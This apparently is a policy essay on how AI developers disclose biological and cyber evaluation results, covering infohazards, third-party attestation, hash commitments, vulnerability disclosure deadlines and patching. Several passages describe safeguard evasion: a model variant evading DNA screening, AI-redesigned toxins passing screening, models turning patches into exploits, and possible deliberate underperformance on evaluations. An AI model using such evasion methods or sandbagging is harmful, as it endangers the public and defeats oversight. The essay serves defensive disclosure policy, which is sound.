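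A third expert gave the example of companies that check DNA orders. They have to decide whether a sequence is dangerous, but the government tells them about only some of the sequences it believes could cause harm. This secrecy weakens one of the main defences against a biological attack. The same expert thought exciting stories about plagues made in garages were more likely to inspire attackers than accurate accounts of how slow, expensive and unreliable the work is. If that is right, a developer that reported where its model failed might deter some would-be attackers.

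Others favoured restraint. One wanted experts to discuss threats openly but never give recipes, and to stop publicising the genetic sequences of new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Another complained about colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining how to misuse it. A third compared biosecurity to the early 1940s, when even the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was closely guarded.

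The bomb comparison is the most relevant to capability results because it suggests that even a bare score could be hazardous. But MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, so this capability is no longer secret. Another report that a model is good at virology adds little, although a report that a model had made a new kind of attack feasible might add a lot.

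Some experts avoided a general rule and varied what they shared by audience, giving details to national security officials and much less to the public. The interviews are weak evidence about AI evaluations, since the experts were discussing biosecurity in general and 80,000 Hours chose people it trusted. But they show that developers can't cite a consensus among specialists when they withhold information.

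*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, an essay by a researcher in the effective altruism movement, argues that secrecy keeps advocates from fully explaining why they want a policy, so officials can't test their reasoning and may grow suspicious. For example, buying powered respirators for just 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, and the case for spending that much depends on threats that advocates are reluctant to describe. One reader replied that advocates could justify many such policies by pointing to natural pandemics or laboratory accidents. Another, who ran a biosecurity grant programme, admitted that some of the secrecy came from lack of time and worries about donors and public relations rather than from hazards. The essay still treats the danger from biological information as very real, and calls for better judgement about it instead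 of less caution.

### Why caution may still be right

Someone could accept most of these complaints and still prefer secrecy. As Wasil and colleagues observed, developers can release withheld information later but can't take back a disclosure. Disclosure also risks much greater harm. A vague report reduces trust in the developer somewhat and lets some errors survive, while the wrong published detail could, at worst, help someone start an epidemic.

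Suppose, for illustration, that a detail has a one-in-a-million chance of enabling an attack that kills ten million people. Publishing it would then cause ten deaths on average, and an example question would have to be very useful to justify that. If the chance is one in a billion, the average falls to a hundredth of a death, and publishing looks much more reasonable. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to choose between the two figures. Lewis and colleagues would lean towards caution when the hazard is this uncertain.

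This is a strong argument for withholding anything that would solve a real problem for an attacker. It is a weaker defence of vague reporting in general, because a vague report can also contribute to an irreversible decision. If a developer wrongly concludes that its model is harmless and publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies. McCaslin and colleagues think public evidence is especially important for such releases. An outsider who spotted a mistake in the test before the release could prevent the kind of harm that secrecy is meant to prevent.

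The two sides also disagree about less than they seem to. McCaslin and colleagues tell developers to leave out hazardous details, and they changed or dropped criteria that the people they consulted thought too sensitive. Most of what remains, such as the number of runs or the graders' qualifications, couldn't help anyone grow a pathogen. The harder decisions concern example questions, elicitation methods and detailed threat models.

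### Third-party attestation

When details are difficult to publish, a developer can use the third-party attestation that McCaslin and colleagues recommend and include the independent body's statement in its model report. For instance, a developer might not want to publish how it bypassed its own safeguards. A government AI institute could read the full account and state whether the attempt was thorough enough for a low score to be evidence of low capability.

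A reviewer who only reads the withheld pages can attest that they exist and match the public summary. With more time and access, the reviewer can also judge whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion, and whether the evidence supports it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside work on AI companies mostly takes measurements and seldom confirms specific claims, partly because the companies' claims are too vague to confirm. An attestation would be more useful if the developer had first stated exactly what score would count as dangerous.

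The clearest recent examples concern non-biological risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In a 2025 pilot, it saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further evidence from Anthropic and commented on the redactions (METR, 2025). It did a similar review of the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and again received an unredacted version (METR, 2026).

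METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private evidence it used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each point where that evidence influenced its conclusions. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought the report did not contain enough evidence to establish this. METR based its own judgment partly on its tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have known that an informed outsider found the argument insufficient.

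No comparable review seems to cover the biological parts of those reports, although Anthropic devoted a chapter of one to novel chemical and biological weapons. Outside bodies have instead run their own biological tests. OpenAI's 2026 model report for GPT-5.5 has sections on external biological evaluations by SecureBio and by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. SecureBio also published a separate account, which discloses that it had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters switched off. The model exceeded all the expert human scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the results on longer tasks were less conclusive. Because SecureBio disclosed its terms of access, readers can tell that the filters didn't lower the scores and that it had only about a week with the model.

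An outside body can report a hazardous finding without revealing how to exploit it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* discloses in its summary that one variant of the model found a way to evade certain DNA screening systems, and that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out in practice. The summary does not explain the method, but readers learn what kind of weakness exists and roughly how serious it is. This is considerably more informative than a risk level, and it seems unlikely to help an attacker much.

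Strictly speaking, SecureBio's tests are an outside evaluation and not an attestation, because they don't show whether OpenAI's own tests were sound. SecureBio's tests may be better evidence of what the model can do, since they don't have to rely on OpenAI's methods. But an outside evaluation can't reassure readers about something the developer left out of its own report.

Either arrangement depends on the outsider's independence. SecureBio has published its conditions for biological work, which build on a standard it developed with other evaluators:

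- **Access.** SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and states publicly if its access was too limited.
- **Money.** It sometimes accepts funding to cover its costs, never on terms that depend on the results, and discloses whether it was paid.
- **Control of the text.** It chooses the methods and writes the public report. The developer sees the report first and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but can't remove unfavourable results.
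- **Hazards.** SecureBio withholds hazardous material itself, using a published category of topics that models should refuse, or after consulting academics, civil society and governments. It states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

The last condition solves much of the problem with ordinary redaction, because someone other than the developer decides what is too dangerous to publish and tells readers whether the omissions matter. It does not prevent the drift Diggans described, since SecureBio's consultants could be just as cautious as his reviewers.

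Practice can fall short of these conditions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that participating companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information. They could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR still regarded this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which companies had to approve some of its reports. After one such review by OpenAI, Sato of METR publicly listed what the company had asked to remove, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and stated that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. Publishing such a list takes almost no effort and lets readers judge the redactions for themselves.

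The proposal also involves a conflict of interest. Several of the researchers behind STREAM work at METR or SecureBio, both obvious candidates to provide attestations. That doesn't make the idea wrong, but it is a reason to involve government institutes as well. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments oblige developers to engage external evaluators and disclose their results, which would at least prevent a company from quietly dropping an evaluator it disliked.

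A reviewer who reads documents still has to trust that they describe what happened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* suggests that inspectors could watch the tests alongside the developer's researchers. The inspectors would need enough access to be sure that the developer was testing the right model, and that access creates security risks. They might also fail to notice if the developer or the model was deliberately underperforming, and the paper says that ruling this out may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

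### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment needs no trusted outsider, but it proves much less. Anthropic uses this method for software flaws that its models have found. It writes a finding in a file and runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public algorithm that turns any text into a fixed-length code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to find a second text with the same hash. Anthropic publishes the hash first and the file later, so readers can run the file through SHA-3-512 and check that the result matches the published hash.

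Anthropic's public ledger of these commitments had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, the entry also shows its status, the date of discovery and severity ratings. The project's name and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure period ends.

A matching hash proves that the developer had this exact text when it published the hash, but not that it had the text any earlier. The commitment dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash, so a sceptical reader should date the commitment from the first copy of the page that someone outside Anthropic saved.

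The hash also does not prove that the finding is correct, since a mistaken report produces a hash that looks like any other. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its findings to maintainers without an independent check, and it warns that they may include false positives. It relies on outside security firms for confirmation. These firms reproduced the reported bugs and judged 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed to be valid.

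A developer could also cheat by committing to many different claims and revealing only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn commitments in the ledger and marking them as withdrawn. Digital signatures prove who issued a result and that nobody has altered it since, but a developer can still sign a misleading result. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the three AI vendors it examined signed their evaluation results, so customers depend on the reports being honest and complete.

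### Why hashes suit biology poorly

A commitment becomes useful when the developer opens it by publishing the file. Carlini and colleagues could promise to open theirs within 135 days because software disclosure follows a timetable. There is no such timetable for a dangerous biological protocol, and if the developer never publishes the file, readers can't learn what it contained.

Publishing only a hash of the file may also fail to hide a biological score. If the file contained one standard sentence giving the score as a whole percentage, a reader could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, but there is seldom a good reason to hide the score.

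Commitments would work better in biology for information that the developer can safely reveal soon afterwards. Before running a test, the developer could publish a hash of a file that states its method of analysis and the score that would count as dangerous, then release the file in the model report a few weeks later. Readers could then check for themselves that the developer hadn't changed the threshold after seeing the result. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to state whether they set such thresholds in advance, and in one of their invented examples the developer registers the threshold with an outside body.

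When an evaluation contains hazardous material, a developer could publish a hash of the full file and let a government institute read the file and attest to what it found. If an investigator later asked whether the institute had seen the real evidence, the developer could show them the file in private, and the hash would reveal any change. The public would still depend on the institute's judgement of the biology, but the developer couldn't secretly change the evaluation after something went wrong.

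## Whether cyber evaluations now call for more secrecy or faster disclosure

AI models have made software flaws easier to find and exploit, and security specialists disagree about how to respond. Some want more secrecy, or at least more time, because maintainers are struggling to keep up and attackers can act quickly on anything that becomes public. Others want faster disclosure because a flaw that one model finds may not stay private for long. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both chose shorter deadlines.

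### The case for restraint

Coordinated disclosure depends on a maintainer being able to read a report, write a fix and release it before the deadline. That is harder when reports arrive faster. According to Silvanovich, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year.

Better reports don't solve the problem of overloaded maintainers. Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had complained about worthless reports written with AI. By April 2026 he no longer considered them a problem, and the share of reports that described real flaws was higher than before AI. But Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes him as expecting the flood of good reports to make overload worse. A good report takes more work than a bad one because the maintainer has to fix the flaw instead of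 just closing the report.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thinks shorter deadlines will add to the strain, warning in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. That is good evidence that volunteers can meet the deadline for Project Zero's unusually clear reports, but it doesn't show that they could do the same for everyone else's reports, or how many years they could keep it up.

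The vendors that receive the most reports from Project Zero also had objections. They worried mainly that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also expected a short deadline to make engineers prioritise Project Zero's reports over more severe flaws reported by others. Finally, they thought a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero found these concerns convincing enough to shorten its deadline in stages.

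Releasing a fix has also become riskier. A patch changes particular lines of code, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see roughly where the flaw was. Security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to help turn patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The same work used to take experienced people days. In a column for SC Media, Itai Goldman, co-founder of a security company, describes a similar test in which his team turned a patch for Drupal, another website tool, into an attack in 51 minutes. A person had to help once when the model got stuck, but Goldman estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

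These two cases show that an attacker can sometimes be ready before most users have installed the patch. Goldman points out that few organisations can safely change a running system in 51 minutes. The cases don't establish a typical time, because both are successes reported by skilled people, and Goldman's company sells security products.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a message to a security mailing list, Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, argues that everyone who distributes a program should release the fix at the same moment, because models help opportunistic attackers with little skill to exploit a patch. That is a reason to keep coordinating fixes even if the flaw can no longer be kept secret. He adds that the right procedure may vary between projects, since some programs update themselves while others take engineers months of planning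 to update.

There is little sign so far that attackers favour the flaws AI finds. The security firm VulnCheck looked at 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%) in the first half of 2026. This roughly matches the rate for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Attackers weren't exploiting the AI-found flaws any faster, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. However, VulnCheck's count can't include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves, which are the main concern of people who want faster disclosure.

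### The case for speed

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while attackers don't know about it. In April 2026, Anand reported a flaw in an online shop that let customers pay nothing for their orders, and the shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asks how many other people found it but didn't report it.

Others have seen the same pattern during embargoes, when everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep it secret while vendors prepare fixes. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before the embargoes ended.

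Some embargoes have failed completely. In one case described by The Decoder, a researcher and several distributors of an operating system agreed to five days of secrecy. Within hours, others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and attacks followed within a day. The embargo failed because its members did not control the information.

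The Linux kernel project now immediately publishes reports that look AI-generated, reasoning that attackers probably know about any flaw an AI can find. GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, chose a 30-day disclosure deadline for all reports, starting in August 2026. Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026) explains that GNOME's maintainers usually either fixed a flaw within a few weeks or left it until the deadline, so most of the previous 90-day window achieved little. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked GNOME's security reports, considered immediate publication too harsh because maintainers might rush their fixes.

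Catanzaro's experience also supports Hutchins's warning. More than five years of the work had worn him down, and he planned to stop taking new reports in November 2026. Nobody else was doing the job when he announced this.

### The new deadlines

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced "90 + 30" with a rule it calls "Full X". It will publish each flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X starts at 90, then falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's own 90-day limit for flaws reported from 1 January 2027.

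| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws, 45 for others |
| If the vendor patches early | Details normally wait for the deadline | Full details usually follow 30 days after the patch |
| If the fix is unusually hard | Rare exceptions, mainly for hardware | A 14-day extension, or a separate timeline for cases such as critical infrastructure |

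The first stage of Project Zero's change is less drastic than it looks. Under the old "90 + 30" rule, a flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77. Under the 90-day version of the new rule, Project Zero will normally wait until day 90. Publication comes sooner than under the old rule only if the patch arrives after day 60. In 2028, however, the team would publish the same flaw on day 30, leaving users without a patch for 17 days.

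Project Zero no longer waits an extra month after a patch before publishing details, because attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Silvanovich argues that the wait gives people a false sense of secrecy. She also wants a rule simple enough to automate, since her team now has too many reports to negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing a vulnerability's details, though it has cut the wait from 45 days to 30. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* explains that users need this time to install the patch. The React and Drupal examples suggest that the delay no longer does much to stop skilled attackers. It may still protect users from people who could run a published attack but could not build one from a patch, even with a model's help.

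Neither organisation can be sure that vendors will keep up. Anthropic admits that it has unpublished reports of serious flaws already past its old 90-day limit, and is giving the maintainers 30 more days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) notes that these flaws have remained open past a deadline three times as long as the new one. This may be partly because Anthropic had not enforced the old deadline in these cases.

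### Whether severity should matter

Anthropic gives serious flaws a shorter deadline than minor ones. Project Zero will give all flaws the same deadline, because Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much a flaw harms users but not how likely attackers are to discover it. A vendor may reasonably leave a minor flaw unfixed for a while, but that doesn't make it any harder to find.

The expected harm from an unfixed flaw depends on how likely an attacker is to find it and how much damage would follow. Project Zero's argument is about the likelihood of discovery. Anthropic's shorter deadline makes sense because of the damage, since a flaw that lets a stranger take over a computer is more urgent than a less harmful one that is equally easy to find.

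Silvanovich may also be wrong about the chance of discovery, since attackers presumably search hardest where a flaw would be most useful to them. But a single deadline has practical advantages. Under Anthropic's policy, the maintainer's severity rating usually prevails in a dispute, so a maintainer who wants another 15 days has a reason to call the flaw minor. Whether deadlines should vary with severity matters less for Project Zero's own work, because the team reports only flaws it considers fairly severe.

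A more serious flaw also does more harm if it is published before anyone has fixed it. A shorter disclosure deadline for serious flaws therefore makes sense only if it gets vendors to fix them sooner.

In biology, severity is the main reason to withhold findings, and it is why Lewis and colleagues set a higher bar for publishing the mousepox paper than for the botulinum sequence. A deadline can make a software vendor work faster, but it can't produce a vaccine in 30 days. Publishing a more dangerous biological finding therefore risks more harm without bringing a defence any closer. Biologists would still have this reason to withhold a finding even if its severity had no effect on the chance of someone else discovering it.

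### The arithmetic of rediscovery

How much a shorter deadline helps depends on how often other people find the same flaw. Two studies measured this in 2017, before AI models did much of the searching. One of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), used 14 years of data, obtained by RAND, on more than 200 attacks that exploited previously unknown flaws. In a typical year, other people discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in a stockpile like this one.

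*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead counts how often two people reported the same flaw to a vendor. Of 2,679 flaws, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report, but that figure doesn't cover a fixed period. Within one year, the rates were 10.2% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android.

A yearly rate can be converted into a 90-day rate by assuming that the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, which fitted RAND's data reasonably well. If 5.76% of flaws are found again within a year, the share not found again within 90 days is 0.9424 raised to the power 90/365, or 98.5%, so the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is 1.5%. The table repeats the calculation for the other rates and for a hypothetical rate of 30% a month, to show what would follow if AI had made rediscovery common.

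| Rate of rediscovery | Chance within 90 days | Chance within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76% a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 10.2% a year (Chrome, Herr and colleagues) | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 21.9% a year (Android, Herr and colleagues) | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 30% a month (illustration) | 65.7% | 30% |

Cutting the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery before publication by one percentage point at RAND's rediscovery rate, but by almost 36 points at a rate of 30% a month.

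The older rates are probably too low. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that RAND counted only flaws that someone later made public, when the greater worry is other governments and criminals who find a flaw and keep it secret. Herr and colleagues also miss those cases, because their data depend on people reporting what they find. RAND's own data can also support a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an attack stays usable for 6.9 years on average before someone else discloses the flaw behind it. At a constant rate, that would mean about 13% of flaws are disclosed within a year, or 3.5% within 90 days.

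The assumption of a constant rate is also clearly wrong for Chrome. Other people reported 6.9% of its flaws again within the first month, almost eight times the 0.9% in the table. Android rediscoveries also cluster early, though the records give only the month of each report. If rediscovery mostly happens early, even a 30-day deadline comes too late to prevent much of it, so shortening the deadline helps less than the table suggests.

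### When a shorter deadline helps

Even frequent rediscovery doesn't justify publishing unfixed flaws. Suppose vendors working to a 90-day disclosure deadline would take 60 days to fix each of 100 flaws. If other people found 30% of the remaining flaws each month, they would find 51 before the fixes, while immediate publication would reveal all 100.

Suppose the deadline is 30 days and vendors fix 90 of the 100 flaws on the last day. Other people would find 27 of those 90 first, and the remaining 10 would become public without a patch. That exposes 37 flaws, compared with 51 under the longer deadline. But if vendors fixed only 60 in time, other people would find 18 of those early and another 40 would be published unfixed, for a total of 58. The shorter deadline reduces exposure only if vendors meet it for more than 70% of the flaws.

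At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.76% a year, vendors would have to meet the shorter deadline for more than 99% of flaws. The argument therefore depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, but it also depends on vendors working faster. The calculation favors short deadlines because it treats a rediscovery as being as harmful as publication, when many people who rediscover a flaw report it and publication tells every attacker at once. However, it also leaves out a benefit of publication, which is that users can protect themselves.

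Silvanovich's record with volunteer projects suggests that vendors could meet a 30-day deadline for well over 70% of some kinds of software. Vendors with complicated products warned that they were not ready, which is a good reason for Project Zero to wait until 2028.

### What people have measured in 2026

There seems to be no published rediscovery rate from 2026 that covers a clear period and could replace the illustrative 30%. Silvanovich argues that several people are now more likely to find the same flaw, and Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but neither gives a number.

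Bagnall wrote in May that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security flaws had been reported more than once, which is the nearest thing to a measurement in the field. He did not say over what period. If it was 90 days, the rate would be about 13% a month, far above the 2017 rates but less than half the rate in the illustration. Another participant in the discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had seen little evidence of duplicates. He had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate.

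In laboratory tests, how often cheap AI models can rediscover a flaw depends heavily on the type of flaw. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on 95 published flaws that an AI system had originally found. Each model had four attempts per flaw and had to identify the same cause, conditions and consequences. The best model found 65. Flaws in web applications written in JavaScript were the easiest, and one model found all 24. In programs written in C, a language used for much of the internet's basic software, the best model found 28 of 45.

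The researchers work for AISLE, the company whose system found the flaws. They also told the models which files to examine, which removed much of the work of searching a large program. The test therefore measures how easily a model recognises a flaw in a file it has been told to examine, and an attacker may never look at that file.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, found much lower success rates on six harder flaws that they linked to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They also gave each model the right file, and they allowed three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, covering two of the six flaws. A Claude model succeeded once, and Kimi K2 never did. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to an older version, Opus 4, so its result is weak evidence about current Claude models.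 The models also had only 15 minutes for each stage of the search, and Anthropic's process was much larger.

These results suggest that the Linux kernel project's reasoning does not apply to every flaw. Eleven people can find a mistake in an online shop within six weeks, while most models may miss a subtle error in an operating system even when they have the right file. A single disclosure deadline would then be too long for the shop and unnecessarily short for the operating system. This difference may not last, because the next public model may find errors that current ones miss.

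Before choosing a deadline, evaluators could partly check this by asking several cheap public models to look for the flaw. Simecek and colleagues spent $66 on twelve rounds of searching, split among three models, and found 70 of their 95 flaws. If public models find the flaw easily, evaluators should assume that attackers can too. A failed search would be weaker evidence that attackers can't, since an attacker might have a better model or more patience.

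### What the deadlines leave open

The new policies cover flaws in particular programs, so they affect only part of an evaluation report, but they should let developers provide evidence for some claims sooner. Carlini and colleagues allowed up to 135 days before opening their hash commitments, which matches Anthropic's old limit of 90 days plus 45 after a patch. The same calculation for serious flaws under the new policy gives 60 days, so a developer that claimed its model could find unknown flaws might be able to show readers real examples two months after reporting them.

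Anthropic's new deadlines do not apply to AI-discovered flaws that no person has reviewed, and Help Net Security notes that the company has not said which deadline does. This gap could especially affect large evaluations, because a model can find flaws much faster than people can review them. If developers set no deadline for unreviewed findings, many of the flaws an evaluation finds could stay private indefinitely, even though other models may be able to find them.

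The policies also do not settle how much to publish about a model's ability to attack software, because a success rate is not a flaw that someone can patch. Publishing the rate can still help defenders. A hospital that learns that a model can turn a patch into an attack within an hour has a good reason to install urgent updates the same day. Attackers gain less from this information because they can test any model they have.

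Deciding when to disclose the method behind a result is harder. Simecek and colleagues based their set-up on a deliberately simple scanner that AISLE had already released, so a developer would protect very little by hiding something similar. But if evaluators found a way of directing a model that let it find the C flaws that all ten cheap models missed, a 30-day wait would not be long enough to fix all the other programs attackers could search with it. The developer could reasonably publish the success rate at once and keep the method among defenders for longer.

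## Whether a fix exists and reaches people in time

The positions described so far all depend on how quickly someone can fix what an evaluation finds. Supporters of open cyber reporting assume that software makers will write patches and users will install them, while supporters of secrecy in biology assume that no patch will come. Neither assumption is reliable, partly because a fix can change the AI model itself, strengthen a checkpoint that an attacker has to get past, or protect the final target, which is an installed computer system or a human body.

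### Changing the model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. If testers find a prompt that gets past the safeguards, the developer can add a filter, and nobody has to install anything. This works the same way whether the prompt asks about a pathogen or a hospital's network.

The developer can also restrict who uses the model. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its work with about 50 partners, that it had not yet released models like Mythos Preview to the public because no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In cyber, restrictions also hinder defenders, who want the same abilities as attackers. Anthropic therefore lets vetted security professionals use some of its models without certain safeguards.

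None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can keep running the model and train away its safeguards. The weights of many protein design tools are already public. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes controlling who can use such tools, which could work for those that developers still control.

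Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft, doubts that protein design tools are the best place for safeguards. He said on a Microsoft podcast that a tool that can design useful proteins can also design harmful ones, and that developers can't recognise a harmful protein by looking at it, as they could an offensive image. He would put more of the safeguards elsewhere in the system.

Restricting a model also gives defenders only limited time. Anthropic expected many other companies to soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders fix during it.

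### 5,087 reports and 629 known patches

Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports (71.5%), and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (12.4%).

Maintainers will probably patch a larger share eventually, because many reports are recent. Some of the flaws listed under 31 October had already gone to maintainers by 2 November. A steady flow of new reports makes progress look worse than it is. If maintainers received 100 reports a month and fixed each one after exactly three months, they would have fixed only half after six months, though they would eventually fix them all.

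Anthropic may also have missed some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them. Some of the reports it sent without an independent check may describe flaws that don't exist, so maintainers would have nothing to patch.

But recent reports can't explain the whole gap. Anthropic had already sent 1,129 unchecked reports by 22 May, along with others that outside firms had checked. Even if all 629 known patches were for the 1,129 unchecked reports, only 56% of those reports would have had a known fix more than five months later. The true share is presumably lower, since some patches must have been for other reports.

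In May, Anthropic knew of patches for 75 of the 530 high-severity or critical flaws it had reported (14%). It said the number was low because it was still early and some fixes had not been counted, but it also admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded people. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws that had not yet been patched.

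Many flaws haven't reached a maintainer, so nobody is working on a patch for them. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the models' findings, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports through that route. Some of the others were duplicates or problems that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many are real bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

Companies can fix their own code much faster because they don't have to send a report to a volunteer and wait. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. An evaluator should therefore expect a much shorter wait for a fix in a commercial browser than for the same kind of bug in a volunteer's library.

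### Patches that users don't or can't install

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it. Verizon, an American telecoms company that publishes a yearly study of security breaches, has measured how long installation takes. According to CyberScoop, it examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited. The organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

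AI models released in 2026 can't be responsible for the delay in patching, because Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out. Organisations had 50% more critical flaws to patch than before, which probably explains some of the delay. The figures are worrying because attackers were already using these flaws, which gave organisations more reason to hurry with them than with most others.

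The median of 43 days is barely shorter than the roughly 45 days Anthropic has usually waited after a patch before publishing full details. Anthropic's new policy cuts that wait to 30 days for flaws reported from January 2027. If organisations don't patch faster, many will still be exposed when the details come out, and skilled attackers may have worked out the flaw from the patch long before then.

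Some systems can't be updated. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of iPhone models released between 2011 and 2017. Apple had built that code permanently into the chips, so the only complete fix was a new phone. The damage was limited because an attacker needed to have the phone in hand.

Other devices can be updated, but with difficulty. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers, and each patient had to visit a clinic to receive it. The update carried a small risk of making the device malfunction, so doctors and patients had to weigh it much as they would a medical treatment.

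Owners of such systems can still protect them in other ways, for instance by disconnecting them from the internet. Anthropic recommends measures such as stricter default settings and a second proof of identity at login, because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time. These measures make an attack harder but leave the flaw in place.

### A patch for DNA screening

In biology, one example of a patch is synthesis screening. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which usually means ordering the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how these companies compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is genuine and has a plausible reason for the order.

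The comparison catches a dangerous sequence only if it resembles one in the database. In October 2023, Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began what became the Paraphrase Project while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They asked whether public AI design tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that screening software would not detect it but the protein would keep its shape, which largely determines what a protein does.

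The researchers began with the poison ricin and generated thousands of altered versions. The screening software at two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, let these versions through. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tested 10,000 versions of a toxin and told The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, that they passed easily.

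Horvitz's team handled the discovery like a software flaw. It told a few trusted people, including White House officials, and set up a group modelled on the emergency teams that respond to computer vulnerabilities. The group worked confidentially for ten months. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team delayed public disclosure until the industry had widely adopted protective measures.

The first fix took only a week or two. But it might have worked for ricin alone, so the team extended the test to ten viral proteins and 62 toxins under export controls or similar restrictions. It produced roughly 76,000 altered designs for these proteins. The team then used a computer to predict each design's shape, and scored how reliable the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original. Designs that did well on both scores were the most likely to work, so screening most needed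 to catch them.

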